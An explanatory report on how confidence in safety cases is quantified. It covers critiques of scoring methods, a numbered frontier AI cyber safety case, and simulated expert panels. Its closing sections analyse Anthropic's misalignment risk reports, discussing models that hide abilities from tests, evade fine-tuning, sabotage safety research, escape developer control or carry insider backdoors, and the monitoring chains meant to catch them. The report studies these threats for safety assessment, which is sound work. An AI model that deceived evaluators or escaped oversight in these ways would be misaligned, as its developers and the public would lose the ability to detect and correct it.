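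The report proposes three tests for future work. Different people applying a method to the same argument should get similar results, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should score about the same, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The last test is the most important, but it is also the hardest to run because accidents are rare and companies keep their safety cases confidential. Diemert's 2026 dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, evaluates the verbal method Certus through a case study and analyses of properties such as stability and sensitivity. This evaluation shows how Certus behaves but doesn't establish whether its results are correct.

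Graydon and Holloway accept that a counterexample proves only that a method can go wrong, not that it usually does, and they do not dispute the underlying probability theory. They argue that whoever proposes a method has to show that it works. Bloomfield and Rushby have replied to several of the counterexamples and argue that their own method is not vulnerable to them.

### One weak subclaim among many

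One of the twelve methods, by Ayoub and colleagues, scores the support for each claim from 0 to 1 and averages the scores when an argument covers a list of hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs, each scoring 0.80, supported the claim that engineers had eliminated 20 of them, and the top claim scored 0.801. They then supposed that one proof used the wrong premises and so showed nothing about its hazard. Cutting that proof's score to 0.05 lowered the top claim's score only to 0.765. In another variant, operating records showed one hazard occurring far more often than the safety limit allowed, and the top claim still scored 0.777. Under this method, the system would be acceptable in all three versions.

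Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their rules are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. With 20 subclaims at 99% confidence and one at 5%, the equally weighted average is 94.5%. They argue that nobody would calculate this average, because reviewers check the logic first and would not accept a subclaim as true at 5% confidence.

That answers the 5% case well, though the protection comes entirely from the reviewers, not the arithmetic. It is less convincing if the doubtful subclaim has 80% confidence, because reviewers might well accept it. The average is then 98.1%, although justified confidence in a claim that needs all 21 subclaims cannot exceed 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that probabilities help in just this situation, by exposing a subclaim that reviewers accepted with less certainty than the rest. An assessor can see such a subclaim in the individual figures, but not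 in the average. Their suggestion to keep the product rule and the sum of doubts as supplementary warnings is more useful. Here the product is 65%, and the gap between 65% and 98% would prompt an assessor to look for the weak subclaim.

### Dividing one subclaim into ten

Suppose an argument covers two hazards, with 95% confidence that the first is under control and 50% for the second. The average is 72.5%. If the developers describe the first hazard as ten narrower ones, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9%, even though the system and the evidence haven't changed.

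Graydon and Holloway found this sensitivity in three of the twelve methods. In one that scores claims from −2 to 2, combining nine hazards into one lowered the top score from 1.85 to 1.25. Their most dramatic figure, however, appears to be an arithmetic error. They report that combining 19 of the 21 hazards in the earlier example into one lowers the score from 0.765 to 0.079, which changes the verdict on the system from accept to reject. The 0.079 comes from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which might still be high enough to accept the system. Even the corrected drop is far too large for a change of wording.

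Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They expect an argument to divide naturally into parts, and they expect confidence in each part to change if developers divide the argument differently. For instance, if developers split one test campaign into ten, each smaller campaign would justify less confidence than the whole.

This reply is only partly convincing. Ten hazards may each have plenty of evidence, so confidence need not fall. Even if confidence does fall, it would have to fall to about 75% for each part to keep the average at 72.5%, and the method does not ensure this.

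Their formula allows a better solution, which is to weight each hazard by its share of the risk. If the first hazard carried half the risk, each of its ten parts would get a weight of 5%. The average then stays at 72.5% however finely the developers divide the hazard. This needs no logical check, but someone must estimate the weights. In every weighted hazard example that Graydon and Holloway found, the weights were equal.

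The product rule errs in the opposite direction. If the assessor again puts 95% on every part, the rule gives 47.5% for the original two hazards and 30% after the split. Developers who knew which rule a regulator used could therefore raise their score by removing detail under the product rule or adding it under the other.

### A hazard list that nobody believes

A Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues calculates confidence that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated two known hazards. With 85% confidence that the hazard list is complete, the result is 89.5%. Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, and the result rose to 90.0%. They then lowered it to 0.1%, and the result fell only to 86.4%. An assessor who was almost certain that the list had gaps would still report high confidence in safety. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lower setting as 0.01%, but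 the published results match 0.1%.)

All three results fit a simple formula:

confidence in safety = 90% × (1 − 4% × doubt about the hazard list)

In effect, the network gives a gap in the list a 96% chance of being harmless. Zhao and colleagues had described one of its tables as "very arbitrary", so the problem is the numbers they chose rather than Bayesian networks in general.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers would reject the argument before any calculation, but here their arithmetic also works without that check. They treat the completeness of the list as a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. The result is 76.5% when that confidence is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%. The 0.09% is a sensible probability that the argument holds, but not a sensible probability that the system is safe.

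This is their most successful reply. The other two depend on careful reviewers or well-chosen weights, and nobody has yet tested whether assessors using the method would provide either.

### How good are the numbers that go in?

Even a perfect formula needs a probability for every leaf of the argument. Engineers have published failure rates for many physical components, but Graydon and Holloway knew of no comparable data on how well a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim. Most methods rely on expert judgement, and none of the papers gave substantial evidence that the experts' figures were accurate.

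An expert is well calibrated if statements they hold with 90% confidence turn out to be true 90% of the time. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) ran a similar check on physicists, using historical measurements of constants such as the speed of light and the margin of error reported for each. The margins were consistently too narrow. Psychologists have found the same overconfidence when they ask people to estimate uncertain quantities. Physicists could at least repeat their measurements and compare them with those of rival laboratories, whereas someone judging whether a bench test represents a hospital ward may never find out whether they were right.

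Small calibration errors have large effects in a long argument. If the 110 leaves of an average published case are independent and the assessor puts 99% on each, the product rule gives 33% confidence in the whole case. If such judgements are right only 95% of the time, the correct figure is 0.4%. If they are right 99.9% of the time, because the assessor is cautious and dislikes extreme numbers, it is 90%. Few people could tell by introspection which of these describes them.

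Multi-legged arguments magnify overconfidence too. Two independent legs with 95% confidence each leave 0.25% doubt. If each leg deserved only 90%, the doubt would be 1%, four times as much.

Hardly anyone could show that they are calibrated well enough to justify the very high confidence a long argument requires. For a 95% chance that all 110 leaves hold, each needs about 99.95% confidence. To show with 95% confidence that an assessor is wrong less than once in 2,000 judgements, a tester would need about 6,000 judgements without a mistake. That is every leaf in about 55 safety cases of this size, and someone would have to establish the truth about each one. A test of 99% confidence needs only about 300 judgements, so assessors can still learn whether they are badly overconfident.

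Replacing the numbers with words does not remove the difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. By contrast, they note that before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

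### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters face the same problem when they divide an event into stages and multiply the probabilities. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy when it makes the event look less likely than it is. The best-known disputed case is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

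| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power over people in very damaging ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost control | 40% |
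| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. According to *power seeking ai and existential risk*, a summary of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later.

In a comment on *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*, the forum post about the draft, one reader thought the original figure was far too low and guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy explained much of the disagreement. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, claims that staged estimates are systematically low in general, though its author is only 75% confident of being largely right.

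Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid, because the chain rule is exact, but people make mistakes in what they multiply. They may estimate a stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages have happened, which makes the product too low if the stages tend to happen together. People also avoid extreme probabilities, even for stages that are almost sure to follow. And if the event can happen without one of the stages, the product leaves out some of the ways it could happen.

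Carlsmith's figures were explicitly conditional, which answers the first complaint in principle, though a person can write "given the earlier steps" without vividly imagining them. The result is sensitive to estimates that are consistently too high or too low. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 2%. Carlsmith replied to critics that not splitting a claim into steps can also mislead, because it can hide how many things must happen for the claim to be true. He added a version with fewer steps and another that estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but accepted that neither covers catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false.

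Estimating the same event in several ways is a sensible response, since a large difference between the answers shows that they are inconsistent, though not which one is right. The later rise in Carlsmith's estimate does not show which is right either, because new evidence could have caused it.

Multiplying too many cautious probabilities makes the final figure too low. In Carlsmith's argument, the steps lead to a catastrophe, so the result understates the danger. The steps in a safety case lead to safety, so the same habit makes the system look more dangerous than it is. A regulator may prefer that error. But overconfidence in individual leaf claims makes the system look too safe, and we can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

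### Counting reasons for doubt

Some researchers avoid such probabilities altogether. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, propose measuring confidence by the number of defeaters that developers have identified and eliminated. The approach, later called eliminative argumentation, draws on Francis Bacon's idea that a hypothesis gains support as people rule out reasons to doubt it.

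Their example is a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time it reaches the block. A single successful test runs three of the four blocks. Goodenough and colleagues count eight defeaters:

- Each of the four blocks might contain an egregious error. The test eliminates three of these defeaters.
- The reasoning from successful runs to the absence of such errors might be invalid. A short proof eliminates this one.
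- The evidence might be bad in three ways: the means of judging the test could be wrong, the results could come from another version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran could be mistaken. Nobody has yet eliminated any of these.

Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4/8, read as "four out of eight". They do not treat it as 50% or reduce it to 1/2, because four open questions are different from one. By comparison, if each block had a one in 1,000 chance of an egregious error, ordinary probability would give 99.6% confidence before the test and 99.9% after it. They think the count explains better than these probabilities why the test was worth running.

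The count's great advantage over a single percentage is that it comes with a list of unfinished work, but it is a poor way to compare arguments. The same program has only two paths from start to finish, and the test follows one of them. An argument by paths would therefore score 1/2 for possible errors where the argument by blocks scored 3/4, even though both use the same test of the same code. The count also gives a far-fetched defeater the same weight as a likely one, a weakness its inventors acknowledged and planned to study.

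Confidence also does not erode in this system. A case with 110 defeaters, all eliminated, scores 110/110, which is considered as complete as 5/5. If each elimination had a 1% chance of being mistaken and the mistakes were independent, the longer case would have a 67% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 5% for the shorter. The score does not include that accumulated doubt. Goodenough and colleagues would write a probability into a top claim such as "the system is safe", and then count the reasons to doubt the claim.

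### The standard of indefeasibility

Bloomfield and Rushby also make the search for defeaters the main test of a case, but they set a standard for when the search can stop. The argument must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the reviewers' judgement that it is sound.

Indefeasibility is a stricter standard than being convinced. A reviewer who believes the pump's list of hazards is complete, but would not be surprised to hear of another, has not met it. The standard still falls short of certainty, and reviewers can be wrong about what new information might emerge. For example, the flaw in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was discovered only after the machine had been running for five years.

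Errors can also accumulate across judgements of indefeasibility. If reviewers make 110 such judgements, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is again 67%. A qualitative standard may make each judgement more reliable, because it forces reviewers to look for objections. Much of Bloomfield and Rushby's defence of their numbers depends on this standard, but it provides no estimate of how reliable the whole set of judgements is.

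### What practitioners use

Few people who write safety cases professionally put numbers on them. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners from industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail, who had an average of 16 years' experience in assuring systems.

| Way of assessing confidence | Practitioners who had used it |
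|---|---|
| Review by peers or independent experts | 19 |
| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| A quantitative method on a real system | 2 |

Thirteen of the 19 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that the methods work, and some thought a baseless figure was more harmful than no figure. Others did not believe people can turn their knowledge of a process into reliable figures for the leaves. One practitioner imagined telling a regulator that a system was 86% certain not to harm anyone, and then having to prove it.

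These opinions are weak evidence about accuracy, since 11 of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had never used one on a real system. The sample is also small, and Diemert and colleagues recruited it from their own professional networks. The responses are better evidence about the obstacles to using the methods. Thirteen practitioners mentioned the extra work, 12 the lack of guidance, and 10 the difficulty of interpreting a result, such as deciding whether 0.82 is high enough to release a system or whether 0.87 would be.

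The one practitioner with a favourable view found it useful to show experts a provisional probability and ask them to revise it. They also called the first search for defeaters in a series of safety cases an "eye opener". The search revealed about 25 problems that earlier cases had missed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix.

Practitioners also had doubts about the qualitative methods. One was uncomfortable with how much people trust peer review. Others said a search for defeaters has no natural end, and that developers can reword ordinary claims as defeaters, which makes a case look more thoroughly tested than it is. Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence applies to these methods too, although a misleading review may do less harm than a misleading percentage if readers trust it less.

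Only six of the 19 had used a confidence assessment to help decide whether to deploy a system, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers, customers or other stakeholders. Eight thought such assessments should be mandatory, and another eight would only recommend them. Many of those who didn't choose "mandatory" said they would have if there were a widely trusted method other than review.

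## What happened when a frontier AI safety case was given numbers?

In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied the product rule and the sum of doubts, both then part of Bloomfield and Rushby's method, to part of a safety case for a frontier AI model. The exercise shows how quickly doubts add up in a realistic AI argument and how hard it is to find trustworthy numbers for one.

### The argument

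*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, developers can list the main threats and test the model against them, for example by measuring whether it helps a novice find weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure. Developers can't write such tests for kinds of attack nobody has thought of, so the template relies on them to monitor for new kinds after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if the case no longer holds. Although the template is an inability argument, this part depends on the developer's response rather than on any limit to the model's abilities.

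The template has no numbers. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk because they thought a numerical one would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. They also recognised that developers would be more confident in some claims than in others, and suggested giving each claim a probability and using these to calculate the probabilities of the claims they support.

Barrett and colleagues did this for the part about novel attacks, after adding deadlines to make it more specific. In their version, it takes at most seven days to detect a novel AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. A separate branch of the argument includes the claim that such an attack would cause no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days. The evidence for this claim is that no past novel attack caused more in the seven days after its detection. That evidence leaves out damage done before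 detection, which could be large if an attack goes unnoticed for weeks. Barrett and colleagues describe the argument's details as hypothetical and do not present it as a strong one.

### Seven components and their values

The seven-day claim rests on three subclaims. Each subclaim has one item of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, for example, that a test of the shutdown procedure represents real conditions.

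| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The model goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A fourth side-claim, given 80% confidence, is that the three stages follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues assumed all seven values to illustrate the calculation rather than measuring them, so the results are not evidence of how safe any actual model is.

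Multiplying the three products gives 21.8%, and including the fourth side-claim reduces this to 17.4%. Adding the seven doubts instead gives 150%, which puts the floor on confidence at zero.

No single improvement would make the argument convincing. If the evidence for detection were conclusive, overall confidence would rise only to 29%. If all three items of evidence were conclusive and the side-claims were unchanged, it would rise to 40%. Even with 95% confidence in every component, overall confidence under the product rule would be only 70%.

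Under either rule, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. That allows a doubt of about one in 140 for a judgement such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product within a day. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, and the seven components are only a small part of the whole case. They expect that confidence in a completed case could easily fall to zero under these rules, and agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are more useful for comparing arguments than as absolute values.

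### A sequence in which every stage must work

Barrett and colleagues suspected that the product rule partly explained the low result. The rule treats the subclaims as independent, but the same budget, staff and research could affect all three stages.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby return to this example and conclude that multiplying is correct. The subclaims form a sequence, because a developer cannot revise a safety case in response to an attack that nobody has detected, and the decision to shut down depends on the revision. Their wording reflects this order, since the deadline for revision runs from detection and the deadline for shutdown from the moment the top claim becomes false. If the figures for the later stages assume that the earlier ones succeeded, then by the chain rule the probability that all three subclaims are true is exactly 21.8%, before including the fourth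 side-claim. If the figures were unconditional, that probability could be anywhere from zero to 48%.

The result is exact only for the claim that the developer meets all three deadlines, which is stricter than claiming that the whole response takes at most seven days. If detection takes two days, revision three and shutdown one, the model is offline after six days, even though the subclaim about detection is false. If a quarter of the responses that missed a deadline still finished within the week, confidence would be about 41% instead of 21.8%. Neither figure accounts for the fourth side-claim. A developer could avoid this loss of confidence by making a claim about the total time and supporting it with timed exercises.

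Any argument in which detection, response and shutdown must all work has the same structure. Overall confidence cannot exceed confidence in the weakest stage, which is 48% here. Reaching 95% overall with three equally reliable stages would require 98.3% confidence in each.

Developers can improve the argument itself by adding a backup within a stage. Barrett and colleagues suggest that monitoring could combine automated analysis of dark web chat groups with threat reports shared by companies' security teams. If each source alone gave 48% confidence in detection, and the two failed independently, confidence in detection would rise to 73% and confidence in the whole sequence to 33%. But the sources may not fail independently, because attackers try to avoid detection and a method that hides an attack from one may hide it from the other. Developers could also remove a stage by suspending the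 model as soon as they detected a novel attack and revising the safety case afterwards, though false alarms would then sometimes shut the model down.

Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take a model offline if its weights are public. Other people can keep running their own copies. Confidence in the shutdown stage would then be close to zero, and so would confidence in the whole sequence.

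The response matters only if a novel attack happens, so 17% confidence in it does not mean an 83% chance of disaster, even for a model that the developer controls. If the chance of such an attack were 5% in a given year, the chance of one that the developer failed to stop within seven days would be about 4%, and some of those attacks would do little damage. The argument does not estimate the chance of a novel attack, so an assessor cannot calculate the level of risk from confidence in the response.

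### Which defeater to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues also used the calculation to decide which doubts developers should investigate first. They considered two defeaters:

- **Late detection.** Past novel attacks, carried out without AI, went undetected for many weeks.
- **Reluctance to shut down.** Decision-makers under pressure to keep a system online have failed to follow shutdown procedures.

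They supposed that refuting the defeater about detection would raise confidence given that evidence from 60% to 85%, which would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%. Refuting the defeater about shutdown would raise the corresponding confidence from 80% to 90%, and confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 20%.

This comparison is more reliable than the totals. Under the product rule, refuting the first defeater multiplies the total by 85/60, or 1.42, whatever the other six values are. Refuting the second multiplies it by 90/80, or 1.13. An assessor who was badly wrong about the rest of the argument would still rank the two defeaters in the same order.

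The full procedure begins with any defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would require the largest changes to the system or the case. Developers then score the remaining ones:

score = (probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort needed to resolve it

Developers can also give each of the three quantities a weight. With equal weights and assumed values, the defeater about detection scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38, and the one about shutdown scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85. The gain in confidence adds little to either score; without it, they would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how much the weights affect the order of the defeaters. The formula is meant partly to uncover fatal flaws early, but the total is hard to interpret because it adds the chance that a defeater is right to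 the benefit of finding it wrong.

The paper leaves open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. If it only restores confidence, an assessor who began at 17% should have lowered that figure on discovering the defeater and would return to 17% after refuting it.

### Attacks that nobody has conceived

If the developers can't fully refute the defeater about detection, Bloomfield and Rushby's method lets them accept the remaining doubt only if it poses a negligible risk. Someone therefore has to judge how likely a missed attack is and how much harm it could do. But the argument relies on monitoring because nobody could assess novel attacks in advance, so the developers lack the knowledge they would need to make that judgment.

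Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other harms from frontier AI and other kinds of safety argument. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, by arguing that society or the system could withstand an attack whatever form it took. They also propose a new category, "contextual doubt", for doubts about outside conditions the developer cannot control. This could remind reviewers to look for such doubts, but it does not help them estimate the risk.

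### A panel of language models

One established way to get real values for the leaves is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues did not have access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model, playing 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies made estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers had varied least between rounds. A copy can be consistently wrong, so this weighting does not necessarily favour the best estimates.

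To test the method, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated and less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters, who sometimes had more than six months of extra information. Calibration is only part of accuracy, though. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The panel tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, so disagreement seemed to be a warning sign, although the evidence was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

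Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about the eight defeaters in the original template. They did not use the panel to set the seven values in their own calculation. The table gives the average over ten runs.

| Defeater | Estimated probability that it is right |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better data than the evaluators for bringing out the model's abilities | 73% |
| Harm from novel attacks outpaces monitoring | 71% |
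| Serious attack methods remain undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose tasks the model does badly | 66% |
| Evaluators cannot see all the ways others have enhanced similar models | 62% |
| The model schemes to hide its abilities and gets past fine-tuning | 19% |

Taken literally, these figures severely undermine the template. The most likely defeater has a 73% chance of being right, so the chance that none of them is right is at most 27%, however they are related. Barrett and colleagues expect further work to remove or reduce most of the defeaters. The figures may also reflect the wording of the questions. Seven very different problems received estimates within 11 points of one another, perhaps because each was a broad statement that something could go wrong.

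The standard deviation over the ten runs was only four to seven points for each defeater. Another run would therefore probably give a similar answer, which lets a regulator check how a developer obtained its figures. Consistent answers could still be wrong, because fifty copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

Newer models can be quite accurate on some related questions. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, asked panels of five simulated experts to predict how well AI agents had done on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and tasks, the predictions were little better than noise. Someone estimating whether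 a company would obey its own shutdown procedure has no comparable results to work from. An average error of around five points would also be far too large for an argument that allows only 0.7 points of doubt per component.

The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. In another test, different experts simulated by the same model initially disagreed by an average of 2.4 points, while the same expert simulated by different models disagreed by 4.8 points. After the experts saw the panel's feedback, the disagreement within each model fell to 0.5 points, but the disagreement between models fell only to 4.4.

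On one question, most of the simulated experts made the same mistake. The panels had to estimate the average ransom that victims of an attack pay, and their briefing gave both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay. Four of the five experts in each panel multiplied the two figures, although the question was only about the amount. Reading the experts' reasons exposed the mistake, which adding more experts probably would not have done. The mistake disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question.

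### From safety cases to models of risk

Two members of the 2025 team, Steve Barrett and Alejandro Tlaie, later joined a larger project that estimates the risk itself. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. A safety case could use such an estimate to support one of its claims about risk, but the estimate is not itself an argument that a system is acceptably safe.

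These models also multiply a chain of probabilities. An attacker has to get through every stage, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it, and experts estimate the chance of success at each stage assuming success at the one before. Conditioning on the previous stage is enough for the chain rule if an attacker must complete the stages in order. As in Carlsmith's forecast, the stages lead to harm, so estimates that are too low for near-certain stages, out of caution, would make the AI model look safer than it is.

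Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes their procedure, which includes simple calibration exercises and a discussion in which skilled forecasters question the experts' reasons. For comparison, Murray and colleagues obtained estimates from five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. These differences carried through the calculation, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total risk was sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less added risk from a more capable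 AI than from a weaker one.

The other eight models relied on simulated experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected loss. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could identify which estimates they disagreed about.

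There is still no agreed method for such work. Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026), although the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods. The nuclear and aerospace industries can calculate risks partly because engineers can specify most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot do the same for general-purpose AI in open-ended use. Barrett's team had the same difficulty with attacks nobody had yet thought of.

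## Which assumptions do frontier AI safety arguments share, and how sure do developers say they are?

Since 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports are close to safety cases for models in use, and they mostly express confidence in words, whereas Barrett and colleagues used numbers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of the reports. The reports and reviews show that the same few assumptions support many parts of the argument.

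### Four ratings in ten months

Anthropic first published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), which covered the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions, meaning actions that the model takes by itself and that its developers would object to. The pilot gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to conceal its behaviour for a long time, but less about harm from a single action. In early 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and an update for Claude Mythos Preview. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2.

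| Report | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| Pilot on Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, August 2026 | Low |

Anthropic raised the rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

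Anthropic's rating of "low" describes the risk, but it seems to also include Anthropic's doubt about its own argument. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the August report, explains that Anthropic's claims alone imply a very low risk from the dangers it analysed. Anthropic chose "low" instead because it had become less certain. Engineers at Sizewell B seem to have dealt with doubt in the same way. A reader cannot tell how much of Anthropic's rating comes from doubt rather than risk.

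Anthropic has also had to withdraw a "very low" rating for the risk from chemical and biological weapons. It gave that rating in February and later revised it to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The bioweapon filters on contractor chats had been off for eleven months without anyone noticing. The revision is rare evidence about how reliable such ratings are, though it doesn't mean that anyone misused the models.

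### Chains and legs in the Opus 4.6 report

The argument about Opus 4.6 rests on three main claims:

- **Prior expectations.** Experience with earlier models, and knowledge of what training rewards, give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- **Alignment assessment.** Tests before release found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals.
- **Inability to undermine the assessment.** The model is too unreliable on complex tasks to have misled the people testing it.

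The claims about the assessment form a chain, because a good test result gives little reassurance if the model could have produced it by deception. The claim about prior expectations is closer to an independent argument, since it would give some reassurance even without the tests.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the model could not have misled the tests and, if it could not, 95% confident in their result. Together these give 85.5% confidence. Suppose also that prior expectations, based on earlier models, give 80% confidence on their own. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is 14.5% × 20%, or 2.9%, so confidence rises to 97.1%. But much of the experience with earlier models comes from similar tests by the same company. If those tests missed the same kind of problem, both arguments would fail in the same circumstances, and confidence could be as low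 as 85.5%.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report generally clear and agreed that the risk was low. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the alignment assessment. That would weaken the chain of reasoning and, if earlier models had the same awareness, the argument's other leg as well.

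### Eight claims about Mythos 5 and Model 2

Anthropic's August report has a more elaborate structure and divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is misalignment that the company has reason to think exists. Pervasive misalignment is unknown but occurs over a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should expose it. Context-dependent misalignment is also unknown, but occurs only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. The risk from each kind is the chance that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

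| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, as Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Claim 4 covers chance and harm together: low | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

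Each factor added to this calculation lowers the estimated risk, which helps the developer's case, whereas adding a premise to a safety argument lowers confidence in it. Three factors of 10%, for example, give a risk of 0.1%. But under the chain rule of probability, each factor must be estimated assuming the earlier ones hold, and Mowshowitz objects to Claim 6 on these grounds. Pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about must already have escaped detection, so the safeguards are probably not stopping it either. Suppose safeguards fail to prevent 30% of the harm from misalignment in general, but 90% of the harm from misalignment that tests have missed. Using the 30% figure would then understate this part of the risk by a factor of three.

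Anthropic adds two risks to these three. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted by an insider, is low. Mowshowitz points out that Claim 8 alone prevents the overall rating from being better than "low", since the total risk cannot be smaller than any of the risks that make it up.

Claim 7 concerns risks that the analysis may have left out. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, escape from the company's control and interference in government decisions, and claims that this threat modelling is sufficient. This claim serves the same purpose as the side-claim about the pump's hazards. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but rejects the claim. Preparing for eight known dangers does not show that a developer could handle one it had not anticipated. The list would be better evidence if it included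 dangers that Anthropic had not specifically planned for.

Claim 5 depends partly on a chain of four steps. A model that tried to do serious harm would have to try repeatedly, some attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors activity, staff would notice at least one, and they would then prevent the harm. If we are 90% confident in each step, given the earlier ones, we can be only about 66% confident in all four. That may be enough for Anthropic's wording that harm is "likely to be mitigated", but the claim would not show that the risk is very low without the other factors.

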